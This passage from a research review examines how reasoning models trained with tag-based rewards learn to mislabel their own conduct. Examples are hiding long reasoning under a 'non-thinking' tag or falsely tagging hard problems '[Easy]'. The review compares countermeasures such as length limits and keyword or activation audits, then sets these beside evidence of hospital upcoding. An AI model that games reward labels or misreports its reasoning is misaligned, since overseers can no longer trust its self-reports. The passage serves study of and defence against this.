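Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, used a much smaller incentive. Their program gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds a fixed bonus, normally 0.05, to any response with the non-thinking tag, whether or not it is correct. The gain from mislabelling is therefore 0.05 at every level of accuracy, compared with 0.6 for AutoThink at 80% accuracy. According to Gan and colleagues, AdaptThink also sets a lower maximum length for non-thinking responses, and this limit is the same for every question.

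Long reasoning about 1 + 1 may take fewer tokens than an honest written solution to a contest problem. A uniform token limit high enough to allow the solution would then also let a model reason freely about easy questions, while a limit low enough to prevent that would reject the solution.

Thinkless, another method that Gan and colleagues evaluated, relies on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Before reinforcement learning, the model trains on about two million examples generated by a far larger model, to teach it what each mode looks like. This dataset is roughly 50 times the size of the one used for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning lowered the model's score on AIME24, a math test, to around 10%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 28.4%, about the same as the original model's score.

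Thinking-Based Non-Thinking (TNT), Gan and colleagues' own method, sets a separate length limit on non-thinking responses for each question. When the model thinks openly, it then writes out a solution, which should be about as long as a non-thinking answer with no hidden reasoning. TNT averages the length of these solutions over a question's thinking rollouts and sets the limit at twice that average. If no rollout used the thinking tag, the limit is 1,000 tokens. Any non-thinking response over the limit gets a reward of −2, even if its answer is correct.

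Training gives a model little incentive to loosen this limit, which it could in principle do by padding the solutions it writes after thinking. Padding doesn't raise a rollout's own reward, and the looser limit helps only the other rollouts in the group, which lowers the padded rollout's relative score.

All the models in the table started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Gan and colleagues evaluated them. The averages cover five benchmarks, but Thinkless used the non-thinking tag on only three of them.

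| Model | Non-thinking tokens, AIME24 | Non-thinking tokens, average | AIME24 responses tagged non-thinking | Accuracy, average | All tokens, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0% | 37.0% | 12,736 |
| AutoThink, stage 1 | 10,845 | 5,876 | 22.8% | 34.5% | 8,140 |
| AutoThink, stage 3 | 4,537 | 2,570 | 13.3% | 40.0% | 6,352 |
| AdaptThink, bonus 0.05 | 4,076 | 2,281 | 44.2% | 36.1% | 5,104 |
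| Thinkless | – | 402 | 0% | 36.1% | 8,373 |
| TNT | 995 | 837 | 1.7% | 41.0% | 5,893 |

TNT combines the highest accuracy with short non-thinking answers. Its figure of 995 tokens on AIME24 should be treated with caution, though, because only 1.7% of responses there carried the non-thinking tag. On hard problems, TNT avoids mislabelling largely by rarely using the tag, as does Thinkless, which is the right behaviour if those problems need thinking. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with TNT used the tag on 14.3% of AIME24 responses and averaged 1,552 tokens under it, so the limit also seems to hold when the tag is used more often.

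Gan and colleagues also trained the model again without the length limit and its −2 penalty, which left AutoThink's plain reward. On the three benchmarks with enough non-thinking responses, they counted how many of those responses contained words typical of deliberation, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Double-Check".

| Training step | Plain reward | TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
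| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

This comparison is the best evidence that a length limit suppresses hidden reasoning, since little else differed between the runs. The problem can also appear late in training. A developer who checked the plain-reward run at step 100 would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The comparison can't establish how much of the 94.2% was due to the tag's extra reward, because both runs gave 2 points for a correct non-thinking answer and differed only in the penalty for length. Isolating that effect would require training a model with equal rewards for the two tags and no length limit.

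### What keywords and length can show

Words such as "wait" or "double-check" don't always indicate hidden reasoning, because people and models write them in ordinary solutions too. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues examined the solutions that the original 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote, after thinking openly, to problems on which AdaptThink chose not to think. Such words appeared in 9.5% of these solutions, compared with 8.2% of the original model's forced non-thinking answers and 7.9% of AdaptThink's. TNT's 5.1% is therefore compatible with no hidden reasoning, though the benchmarks differed. The 94.2% in the plain-reward run is too high to be explained by ordinary use of these words.

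For a 7-billion-parameter model, the baseline was much lower, with 0.9% of forced non-thinking answers containing words typical of reasoning, and AdaptThink raised this to 4.2%. The increase is small but real, and Zhang and colleagues suggest removing it by giving such responses a reward of zero. If the program identified them by their vocabulary, though, training would favour reasoning that avoids those words, and the count could fall while the reasoning remained, so the count is a more reliable measure when it isn't part of the reward.

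Length is harder for a model to disguise, but it is also harder to interpret because baselines for the same model vary widely. Zhang and colleagues had the original 1.5-billion-parameter model answer AIME24 problems with an empty thinking section, and it averaged 2,190 tokens. Tu and colleagues got 5,793 from the same model with a different prompt and a longer maximum response. AutoThink's final 4,537 tokens and AdaptThink's 4,076 fall between these baselines, so on length alone neither is clearly worse than the original model, which was never rewarded for its tag. The 10,845 tokens after AutoThink's first stage are well above that range.

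Non-thinking responses can exceed 10,000 tokens even without a reward for the tag. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a 1.5-billion-parameter baseline that always answers in non-thinking mode. It averaged 10,751 tokens on AIME24 and got 9.1% right, while its thinking counterpart averaged 35,829 tokens. The ratio of non-thinking to thinking length is therefore more informative than either length alone. It was 0.30 for this baseline and 0.91 in AutoThink's first stage.

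### Tags for the difficulty of the problem

AdaCtrl, in which only the "[Easy]" tag activates a reward for brevity, uses a label about the case. With the weights Huang and colleagues used, the total is

reward = correctness + 0.5 × tag match + 0.5 × brevity.

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The tag match is 1 if the tag agrees with the model's success rate over the 16 rollouts for that problem, 0 if it disagrees, and −1 if there is no tag. Brevity is zero under "[Hard]". Under "[Easy]" it is

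brevity = (1 + cos(π × length ÷ longest length in the group)) ÷ 2,

which falls from nearly 1 for a very short response to 0 for the longest one in the group. A correct answer to a problem that the success rate classifies as hard then earns the following.

| Tag and length | Full reward | Without the tag match |
|---|---|---|
| "[Hard]", any length | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| "[Easy]", a fifth of the longest | 1.45 | 1.45 |
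| "[Easy]", half of the longest | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| "[Easy]", the longest | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the reward for a matching tag, a model could gain almost 0.5 points by falsely tagging its answer "[Easy]" and keeping it short. At a fifth of the maximum length, the gain is 0.45, enough to offset a loss of about 23 percentage points of accuracy from answering too briefly. The tag-match reward removes this gain because it is worth 0.5, and the gain from brevity is always less than that. If a designer gave brevity more weight than the tag match, a false "[Easy]" tag would again increase the total reward for short enough answers.

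At a fifth of the longest length, the honest tag earns only 0.05 more, assuming the model correctly predicts how the problem will be classified. The model must write the tag before the success rate across the other rollouts is available. Suppose it assigns probability q to the problem being classified as hard and would be equally accurate under either tag. "[Hard]" then has the higher expected reward only if q is above (1 + brevity) ÷ 2, which is about 95% for a response a fifth as long as the longest. In doubtful cases, "[Easy]" therefore has the higher expected reward, unless brief answers would reduce accuracy, where each percentage point lost subtracts 0.02.

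AdaCtrl also differs from AutoThink in how a false tag affects the reward. In AutoThink, the tag itself raises the reward for a correct answer, whereas AdaCtrl's "[Easy]" tag raises the reward only if the response is short. A model that wrote "[Easy]" on a hard problem and then reasoned at full length would lose half a point, so it has no incentive to hide long reasoning this way. The risk is that it will give a short, careless answer to a hard problem.

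Huang and colleagues found that the trained model tagged more than 99% of GSM8K school word problems and 76.2% of MATH500 problems "[Easy]", and most AIME problems "[Hard]". These shares match the datasets' order of difficulty, but they could do so even if many individual tags were wrong. The model answered 91.0% of GSM8K problems correctly, so it tagged at least 8% "[Easy]" and answered them incorrectly. Some of those tags may still be correct, because an easy problem is one the model usually solves, and the model can fail a single attempt at such a problem.

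The tags still affected how the model responded. Forcing "[Easy]" on AIME24 cut response length from 16,890 tokens to 1,652 and lowered accuracy from 21.3% to 14.6%. Forcing "[Hard]" on GSM8K increased response length from 349 tokens to 2,058 and raised accuracy slightly. In AutoThink, by contrast, a forced tag shortened responses by an eighth.

No run tests the effect of the tag match on its own. The comparison run rewarded only correctness, dropping both the tag match and brevity, so it can't separate their effects. Huang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model beforehand on 8,000 examples, half of them easy problems with short answers tagged "[Easy]" and half hard problems with long answers tagged "[Hard]". Those examples may partly explain the model's accurate tags.

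### Declaring a task impossible

An agent can also label a task as infeasible and stop, which would benefit it if the reward excused failure on infeasible tasks. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how well models make this judgement when their reward doesn't depend on it. They ran three models on tasks that require software tools, then removed the tools that all the successful attempts had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that over 94% of a sample were impossible.

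Nine models then had to decide before starting whether to stop. They wrongly continued on 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the impossible tasks. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with long chains of tool use, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued 99.1% of the time. Splitting the work between a planning agent and an executing agent cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

The models gained nothing from these false labels, so the errors give a rough idea of how often an honest agent mislabels a task. But the errors are all in one direction, with models treating impossible tasks as feasible. A model that declared every task impossible would score perfectly on this measure, so Cheng and colleagues plot it against success on the original, feasible tasks. Anyone who attaches a reward to "infeasible" would need both figures from before training, because models now tend to stop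 too seldom and the reward would push them towards stopping too often.

### Collapse onto one tag

When a model's tag affects its reward, training often ends with the model using only one tag, which then carries no information, whether or not it is accurate. Tu and colleagues saw this happen in both directions. With the plain AutoThink reward, the model soon began thinking on every problem. When they added a reward for short correct answers, it stopped thinking altogether.

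The first result follows from the arithmetic for honest answers. On MATH, the original model was right 83.1% of the time with thinking and 70.4% without. Short answers break even at an accuracy of (1 + 0.831) ÷ 3, or 61%, so not thinking earned a higher reward. Short answers fell below the break-even on each of the study's other four benchmarks. On AMC23, for example, they were right 49.0% of the time and needed 54%. If the training problems were similarly hard, a model that used the tags honestly would learn to think almost every time.

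Under the same reward, Gan and colleagues saw hidden reasoning, while Tu and colleagues saw collapse into open thinking. The reason for the difference is less clear, but it may lie in the model's early non-thinking responses. If these are short and often wrong, the model stops using the tag. If some contain long reasoning and succeed, training reinforces the tag and the reasoning together. Gan and colleagues tracked words and lengths in this run but not how often the model used the tag, so we can't tell from their data whether this explanation is right.

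To prevent collapse, Tu and colleagues adjusted the rewards in the first stage according to the share of each tag in the training batch. Once a tag passes half of the batch, its rewards shrink and its wrong answers cost more. This also moves the point at which a false tag pays:

- With the batch evenly split, it pays above 50% accuracy, as under the plain reward.
- With three quarters of the batch tagged "thinking", it pays above 25%.
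- With three quarters tagged "non-thinking", it never pays.

The adjustment therefore acts as a quota on tags. It stops the false tag from taking over, but when most responses are thinking ones, it gives the model an incentive to use the non-thinking tag on problems it mostly fails. The formula doesn't measure what follows the tag, so a model can meet the quota without thinking any less. The first stage used this quota, and its non-thinking responses on AIME24 were almost as long as its thinking ones.

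A model can collapse into non-thinking even when the tag earns no bonus. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, trained a model that reads documents and opens each answer with a thinking or non-thinking tag. Under ordinary GRPO, it quickly stopped thinking on every question, however complex. They attribute this to GRPO spreading a response's reward over its tokens, which gives each token of a short answer a larger share.

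Xu and colleagues describe the same bias and a second one that comes from comparing rollouts within a group. If eight rollouts are all correct, and four get 2 points for not thinking while four get 1 for thinking, the average is 1.5. The four thinking rollouts then have a negative advantage, so the update discourages them even though they are correct. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues compute advantages from correctness alone, then add a small bonus to correct short answers, which leaves the advantages of correct long answers unchanged.

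They also found that the tag's learning signal is very small compared with the combined signal from the thousands of tokens that follow it. When the tag was weighted like any other token, the balance between the modes hardly changed during training. A weight of 10 gave stable results, and larger weights made the model commit too early to thinking on problems it could have solved without it.

AdaptThink uses a blunter method to avoid early collapse. Its original model never skipped thinking on its own, so the training program forces the tag, making half of the rollouts non-thinking and half thinking throughout. As Zhang and colleagues raised the bonus for non-thinking responses from 0 to 0.1, the share of responses tagged non-thinking on AIME24, a set of hard problems, rose from 0.2% to 83.5%. The average change in accuracy over three benchmarks went from a gain of 5.5 points to a loss of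 0.5. The largest bonus also saved the most tokens.

Wang and colleagues reward the answer and the tag separately. The answer's tokens earn reward only for the answer's quality, so the answer gains nothing directly from carrying a particular tag. The tag's reward first favours uncertainty between the modes and later favours a firm choice. It also rises with the accuracy of the tag's mode relative to the other mode on the same question. But if the non-thinking mode contained hidden reasoning, it would be more accurate, and its tag would earn more reward as a result.

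### Reasoning that leaks without an incentive

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also produce long non-thinking responses when the tag brings no reward, so not every such response can be attributed to the reward.

Three hybrid Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, were trained entirely in non-thinking mode. The prompt template set this mode by inserting an empty thinking section before every response, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The models therefore had no label they could choose to increase their reward.

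Responses still grew longer. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses went from 2,700 tokens to 7,200 and from 1.3 reflective words or phrases to 13.0, while its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. The smaller models changed in the same direction. None of the models wrote or reflected as much as the original models did in open thinking, where responses had 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and about 120 to 130 reflective words or phrases.

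Zhu and colleagues tested whether the gain came from reasoning that the models already had in thinking mode, since longer answers could also mean that the models had learned better mathematics. They used the original model as a judge, comparing the probability it assigned to each response in thinking mode and in non-thinking mode. In 94% of paired comparisons, the trained 8-billion-parameter model's responses scored as more typical of thinking than the original non-thinking responses. This test is better than a word list because it uses every token and because the reward did not depend on the judge's scores.

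Using only the original model, they also identified the eight directions in its internal activations that best separate the two modes. While the trained model was generating answers, they replaced its activity along those directions with the original model's. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy and shortened responses from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Putting the trained model's activity along the same directions into the original model gave it half of the gain. Replacing the trained model's activity along eight directions chosen for their overall variance removed only 22% of the gain, and using eight random directions had almost no effect.

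A further test exaggerated the effect of training by multiplying the changes it had made to the model's weights. At three times the trained change, 51% of responses contained the marker that closes a thinking section, although the template had already closed it. The marker appeared near the end of the response, at almost exactly the point where it appears in open thinking. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 non-thinking responses. Accuracy rose as the changes were multiplied further, reaching at most 72%, just under the 74% that the original model reached by thinking openly.

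The apparent cause is that thinking helps the model answer correctly. Among responses to the same question, correct ones resembled thinking mode more than wrong ones did, by an average of 3 percentile points. GRPO reinforces the correct ones, so it pushes the model towards thinking even though no one scored the mode. In a single trial update, correctly assigned advantages moved the model's activations towards thinking mode. Shuffling the advantages within each group moved the activations slightly away from it, and reinforcing every response equally barely moved them.

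A model can come to label its own conduct falsely in two ways, and the transcript can look the same in both. In incentive-driven mislabelling, the favourable label earns a higher reward, and training reinforces both the label and whatever conduct helps it earn that reward. In incidental mislabelling, the label has no effect on the score, but training changes the conduct until the label no longer describes it.

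Older results also fit the incidental account. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey, cites studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often reasoned even when told to answer directly, while models trained by imitation followed the instruction. AdaptThink allows a more direct check because its bonus can be set to zero. In Gan and colleagues' evaluation, non-thinking responses on AIME24 averaged 5,468 tokens with no bonus, 6,549 with a bonus of 0.02, and 4,076 with a bonus of 0.05. If the bonus were the main cause, length should have risen steadily with it. The comparison is loose, since a larger bonus also changes which problems get the tag, and reports differ on how often the zero-bonus model used it on AIME24 (11.3% according to Gan and colleagues, 0.2% according to Zhang and colleagues).

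Incentives probably still contribute. AutoThink's first-stage non-thinking responses on AIME24 were 64% as long as the original model's thinking responses, compared with a little over 40% for Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model on its AIME problems. But the models and training lengths differed, and all the training experiments here used models of at most 8 billion parameters, nearly always on mathematics. No one has compared the plain AutoThink reward with an otherwise identical reward that ignores the tag.

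The difference affects the choice of countermeasure. Scoring both tags equally removes the gain from mislabelling, but Zhu and colleagues' models had no such gain. TNT's length limit, or an audit of the transcript, penalises a mismatch between tag and conduct whatever its cause. An auditor who finds long reasoning under a non-thinking tag should be cautious about attributing it to the reward for the tag, because removing that reward might leave much of the reasoning in place.

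## Hospital coding when payments and penalties change

A developer who suspects that the reward affects how a model tags its cases can retrain the model with a different reward. Researchers can't do this with hospitals, and a rise in serious diagnoses may mean that patients are sicker. Daniel Crespin and colleagues at the research organisation RAND estimated that changes in coding since 2011 were associated with $14.6 billion of hospital payments in 2019, including $4.6 billion from Medicare, according to Medical Economics. They adjusted for patients' demographics, existing illnesses and length of stay, but they would have counted any extra sickness that those measures missed as a change in coding.

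A rule that changes what a label is worth on a fixed date creates a natural experiment. Patients who arrive just after the change are much like those who arrived just before, so a sudden jump in the labels probably comes from a change in how hospitals label patients. The jump doesn't prove that the new labels are false. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, use "upcoding" for everything from careful documentation of every accompanying illness to manipulation of the record. Estimates of upcoding in this literature can therefore include true diagnoses that hospitals had previously left out.

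### Coding the same charts again

Researchers can also separate the effect of sicker patients from that of changed coding by having someone else code the charts. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) did this for a nationally representative sample of 7,887 Medicare charts to explain a rise in the case-mix index, the average payment-group weight of Medicare's hospital patients, between 1986 and 1987. The rise brought hospitals an additional $1 billion.

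About two thirds of the increase reflected patients who really were more complex. Most of the rest came from hospitals coding more completely in general, and a little came from changes to the software that sorts stays into payment groups.

Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991), in *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?*, found that the case-mix index rose by about 3.3% between 1987 and 1988, at a cost of $1.5 billion, and that only half of the increase was true change. Changes in coding and administrative practice therefore accounted for roughly $750 million, compared with about $330 million a year earlier.

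The second coder sees only the chart. If a doctor wrote down an overstated diagnosis, an honest second coder will usually repeat it and count it as true. Re-coding is therefore better at detecting overstatement by the billing office than by staff on the ward.

### The 1988 price change

Of Medicare's 473 payment groups, 190 came in pairs, with a better-paid "top" group and a "bottom" group for the same diagnosis. Until 1988, the top group was for patients over 69 and for younger patients with complications. Medicare's analysts found that older patients without complications cost little more than younger ones, so the agency dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. According to Dafny and Dranove, payments rose by an average of 11.3% for top groups and fell by 6.2% for bottom groups, which raised the value of a recorded complication by about $550 per admission.

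*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) studies the effects of this change, which affected 43% of Medicare admissions. The change was useful for research because the new prices did not result from a change in what hospitals were spending on those patients. Medicare usually raises a price after costs have risen, so researchers can't easily tell which caused which.

A simple before-and-after comparison would still mislead. A complication on an 80-year-old's chart had not affected the payment before 1988 but determined it afterwards, so even honest hospitals would have started recording such complications. Dafny therefore compared the pairs with one another. Every pair now required a recorded complication for the top group, but the price gap had widened much more in some pairs than in others.

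Using a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991, Dafny found that hospitals moved more patients into the higher-paying group where the difference in payment between groups had grown more. This brought them an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year. The finding is strong evidence that money affected the codes but weaker evidence that the codes were false, since a hospital with too few coders would also look hardest for real complications where they paid best.

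Dafny then checked whether care had changed along with the codes. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), lists the measures: total costs, length of stay, surgeries, days in intensive care and deaths in hospital. For the diagnoses whose prices had risen, Dafny found little change in any of these, with elective diagnoses as an important exception, and little change in the number of admissions. Hospitals did spend the extra money on patients, but they spread it across all diagnoses. Hospitals thus responded to the higher price for complicated cases mostly by changing how they coded them, with little change in treatment.

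### Which hospitals relabel most

Dafny found a stronger response among for-profit hospitals. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, examined the same question using pneumonia. Doctors often struggle to tell ordinary pneumonia from the more serious "respiratory infections" category, which paid about $2,000 more. They tracked the share of all these admissions that fell in the most expensive group from 1989 to 1996.

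| Type of hospital | Rise in the most expensive group's share, 1989–1996 |
|---|---|
| Not-for-profit throughout | 10 points |
| For-profit throughout | 23 points |
| Converted to for-profit | 37 points |

Ownership didn't fully explain upcoding. There was some evidence that in areas dominated by for-profit hospitals, not-for-profit hospitals upcoded almost as much as the for-profit ones.

A rising share could also mean that some hospitals had begun to admit sicker pneumonia patients. But the share fell significantly after 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity made the label riskier, and there is no obvious reason for patients to have become healthier just then. Government reviewers had also checked charts directly, re-coding a national sample of 1988 stays in the respiratory-infection group on a blinded basis for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *DRG 79 Validation Study Update* (1993).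 Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, write that a large record review by the same office definitively established that hospitals had upcoded. But a 1988 sample can't show how much of the rise over the next eight years came from upcoding.

Relabelling can also spread when hospitals come under new management. Dafny and Dranove calculated each hospital's "room to upcode", which is how much its average payment weight would rise if it moved every bottom-group patient to the top group. Using all of this room would have added about five percentage points to operating margins, when typical margins were below two percent. Between 1989 and 1992, independent hospitals with more unused room were more likely to join for-profit systems, mostly by hiring an outside company to manage them. After joining, these hospitals upcoded more than similar hospitals that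 stayed independent.

Hospitals with more room to upcode were no more likely to make such moves before 1988 or after 1992, when the government was cracking down on Medicare fraud, and in no period were they more likely to join a not-for-profit system. Hospital boards may have wanted only better finances, without knowing that the new managers would improve them partly through coding. An optimiser does something fairly similar when it reinforces whatever label came with a high score.

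### Shading a measured quantity

A newborn's weight is read from a scale and requires less judgement than diagnosing a complication, but it can still become a self-label if the hospital records it and the payment jumps at certain thresholds. True birth weights vary smoothly across a threshold such as 1,500 grams. If the records contain too many babies just below it and too few just above, someone has probably altered some of the recorded weights. This test is unusually clean because it doesn't require patients to stay the same over time.

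Jürges and Köberlein, in *What Explains DRG Upcoding in Neonatology?* (2015), studied upcoding in Germany, where payment has depended partly on birth weight since 2003. They estimated that hospitals had shifted at least 12,000 preterm babies into lower weight classes and gained more than €100 million. The shifting was more common at thresholds where the payment changed more. In Japan, recorded weight largely determines how long a baby may stay in intensive care at the insurer's expense. Shigeoka and Fushimi, in *Supplier-Induced Demand for Newborn Treatment* (2014), found that hospitals there manipulated recorded weights after a payment reform made intensive care relatively more profitable. The hospitals also changed the treatment itself by using more intensive care.

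The German records suggest that staff used some judgement when they falsified birth weights. At a given birth weight, they were more likely to alter the number for babies who would probably need expensive care. A difference of a few grams is a poor guide to a baby's needs, so some of the false weights may have moved the payment closer to the real cost, though an audit of the weights would still count them as false.

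### "Present on admission" as a label that decides a penalty

The closest hospital parallel to the routine/exceptional example began in October 2008, when Medicare stopped paying extra for certain preventable infections that patients caught in hospital. It still paid extra if the hospital coded the infection "present on admission", which generally requires detecting it within 48 hours of the patient's arrival. A hospital can avoid the penalty by preventing infections, mislabeling hospital-acquired infections as present on admission, or leaving them off the claim.

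Bastani and colleagues compared states because claims had not distinguished the two kinds of infection before the policy, so the labels could not be compared before and after it. By January 2008, twenty-six states required hospitals to report harmful events to a state agency. In eight of them, including New York, Florida and Massachusetts, hospitals had to provide at least two of three details: the patient's record or billing number, a full description of the event, and its root cause. No payment depended on these reports, but states could inspect hospitals and fine them for deliberate misreporting. A hospital that has to give the state a traceable account of an infection may find it harder to tell Medicare something different.

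In a sample of Medicare stays from 2009 and 2010, the study examined bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) and urinary infections from catheters. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts and are not adjusted for differences between patients.

| | Eight strict states | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the sample | 230,794 | 690,743 |
| Infection labelled "present on admission", per 10,000 stays | 66.4 | 84.7 |
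| Infection labelled hospital-acquired, per 10,000 stays | 8.6 | 7.8 |

After adjustment, states with strict rules had 12.1 fewer infections labeled "present on admission" per 10,000 stays than other states, and 5.2 more labeled hospital-acquired. The argument depends mainly on these differences being in opposite directions. If the states differed only in how prone their patients were to infection, both numbers should be higher in the same group of states.

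The argument also depends on hospitals in strict states being at least as good as other hospitals at preventing infections and at detecting those that patients already have when they arrive. Otherwise, their low count of "present on admission" labels could mean they were failing to detect infections at admission. Bastani and colleagues couldn't observe either ability directly, so they used general measures of quality. Hospitals in strict states had lower death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. They also did better on most time-limited tasks, such as removing a urinary catheter within two days of surgery (87.8% of patients versus 85.6%).

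Another problem is that states may have adopted strict rules because their hospitals had many infections. Bastani and colleagues therefore used indices of taxation, government size and labour regulation as instrumental variables, meaning that these should predict whether a state regulates strictly but have no other connection to its infection rate. That assumption may not hold, because high-tax states differ from low-tax ones in many ways, but Bastani and colleagues argue that any remaining bias would probably make their estimate too small.

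### How many of the labels were false

To estimate how many labels were false, Bastani and colleagues assumed that their adjustment had captured every relevant difference between patients. They treated all the excess "present on admission" labels outside the strict states as false, and all the strict states' labels as true. This gave 10,817 false labels a year out of 58,520, or 18.5%.

That percentage understates how often hospitals facing a penalty chose the false label, because most infections labelled as present on admission really were. The sample implies that hospitals in those states reported about 5,380 infections a year as hospital-acquired. If another 10,817 were falsely labelled as present on admission, hospitals mislabelled about two thirds of the hospital-acquired infections that appeared on claims.

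The estimate may be too high. If hospitals were only switching labels, the infections missing from one category would appear in the other, and the two adjusted gaps would be equal. The gaps are 12.1 and 5.2, so strict states must have had fewer infections overall. Their hospitals may have prevented more, which would fit the argument, or their patients may have been less prone to infection in ways that the adjustment missed. Counting only the 5.2 as switched labels would give about 3,600 false labels a year, or 6% of the favourable ones. Even then, about 40% of reported hospital-acquired infections would have carried the wrong label.

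The evidence on hospital-acquired infections is also thin. The strict states had only 198 such reports in the sample, and the raw gap of 8.6 against 7.8 could be due to chance, so this half of the argument depends on the instrumental variable. When Bastani and colleagues tried seven other definitions of "strict", the gap in "present on admission" labels remained under all of them, but the gap in hospital-acquired labels was statistically insignificant under two. Having a reporting system made no clear difference by itself to either label, while requiring information that identified the patient was associated with one of the more consistent effects.

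The cost estimate of $200 million a year is much less certain than the count. About $173 million of it (confidence interval $2.2 million to $989 million) comes from 1,561 bloodstream infections, at an estimated added cost of $110,800 each. But the label affects only whether an infection can move the stay into a better-paid group, so Medicare's actual loss could be far smaller.

The label often makes no difference to the payment, because a patient with another serious complication stays in the higher-paying group whatever the hospital writes about the infection. Some researchers suggest that the policy did little to reduce infections because so little money was at stake, and patient-safety groups called for larger penalties. In October 2014, Medicare added a 1% payment cut for the hospitals with the worst reported rates. Bastani and colleagues warn that this may increase mislabelling, since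 the new penalty uses the same self-reported data and hospitals with many infections gain most by hiding them. Hospitals that report accurately would then look worse than those that don't.

### What record reviews and coders add

Bastani and colleagues describe two reviews that checked "present on admission" labels against medical records and reached opposite conclusions. Meddings and colleagues read 80 records of catheter infections at the University of Michigan in 2010 and found that 18 were wrongly labelled. A federal review of a few hundred records from across the country, published in 2012, found very little upcoding. Bastani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and the rarity of these infections. Their own result is closer to Michigan's, but the Michigan review covered a single health system, so the national rate of mislabelling remains unsettled.

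Interviews suggest that a label can be false without anyone deciding to lie. Bastani and colleagues spoke to 17 members of a quality-reporting team, mostly nurses, at a large hospital. The people who assign codes there have no medical training and work from doctors' notes, which are often sparse. Meddings and colleagues had learned that coders aren't allowed to take a diagnosis for payment purposes from nurses' notes, even though nurses are often the first to notice an infection. Doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics without ordering the culture that would confirm an infection and show when it began. Agencies also define "hospital-acquired" differently.

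Coders are supposed to label unclear cases as hospital-acquired, but the interviewees said that coders may face pressure to do the opposite, and that billing software often fills in the better-paid diagnosis for the coder to accept or change. A hospital could fix much of this by hiring someone to check the codes, but that can cost more per year than the penalty. The incentive may therefore work mainly by making it unprofitable to correct mistakes that increase the hospital's revenue.

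### When more coding is more accurate coding

Every billing code takes effort to document. To bill for diabetes, for example, a coder needs a test result in the right range, from a test that a doctor ordered and recorded. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016) argue that hospitals may leave true diagnoses off their claims because documenting them takes too much effort. If documentation becomes easier, recorded severity rises and becomes more accurate.

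They separated the two explanations using another change in Medicare's rules. Until October 2007, a chronic disease was enough to count as a complication. Afterwards, a hospital generally had to document a new acute illness or an acute episode of the chronic one. In payment groups with two levels, the share of patients at the higher level fell from 73.8% to 28.1% in a year. Hospitals used the higher level slightly more often when its price advantage grew, but only before the change. This suggests that stricter evidence requirements can weaken the link between price and label.

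After the new requirements took effect, the share of patients coded at the higher level rose by 2.0 percentage points at hospitals with electronic records, relative to hospitals without them. The share rose by 2.7 points for medical patients but fell by 1.9 points for surgical patients. Surgeons use these systems less, so the pattern is consistent with electronic records making the required documentation easier. There was no matching jump in how far patients travelled or in their number of diagnoses or procedures.

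But electronic records can also make unjustified coding easier, for instance by letting doctors copy old diagnoses into new notes. A rise in labels that pay more could therefore reflect either justified or unjustified coding. A better test uses labels that cost the hospital money, because a hospital that upcodes should report fewer of them. Gowrisankaran and colleagues examined the infections and other preventable harms that Medicare stopped paying for in 2008. Hospitals with electronic records reported more of these as hospital-acquired than the comparison hospitals did, by between 16% and 34% of the sample average.

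This finding is compatible with that of Bastani and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Gowrisankaran and colleagues compared hospitals with and without electronic records, so mislabelling that was equally common in both groups wouldn't appear in their result. The groups also differed in hospital size, with an average of 264 beds at the 1,522 hospitals with electronic records and 111 at the 256 without them.

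A hospital could mark a condition as present on admission, as hospital-acquired, or as having insufficient documentation, and Medicare refused the extra payment for both of the last two. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that hospitals with electronic records reported more hospital-acquired conditions because they marked fewer cases as having insufficient documentation. Changing that label to "hospital-acquired" doesn't reduce the hospital's payment for that stay, though it may harm its reputation. The finding is therefore good evidence that electronic records made the labels more complete, but weaker evidence that hospitals were reporting against their own interest.

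Nationally, inconclusive cases fell from 2.88% of all stays in 2008 to 0.06% in 2009, while stays with a condition labelled hospital-acquired rose only from 0.18% to 0.31%. Hospitals must therefore have given most of the resolved cases the favourable label. That isn't suspicious in itself, because the hospital-acquired share of stays with a definite label was similar in both years, at about 8% and 7%. A sharp improvement in completeness is therefore very weak evidence about whether hospitals label cases honestly.

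### A longer claim form and fewer apparent readmissions

Recorded severity can also rise because a claim form has room for more diagnoses. Congress created Medicare's readmission penalty programme in March 2010. The programme counts patients who return to hospital within 30 days. Penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The programme adjusts for how sick patients are, using their age, sex and the diagnoses on their claims from the previous twelve months.

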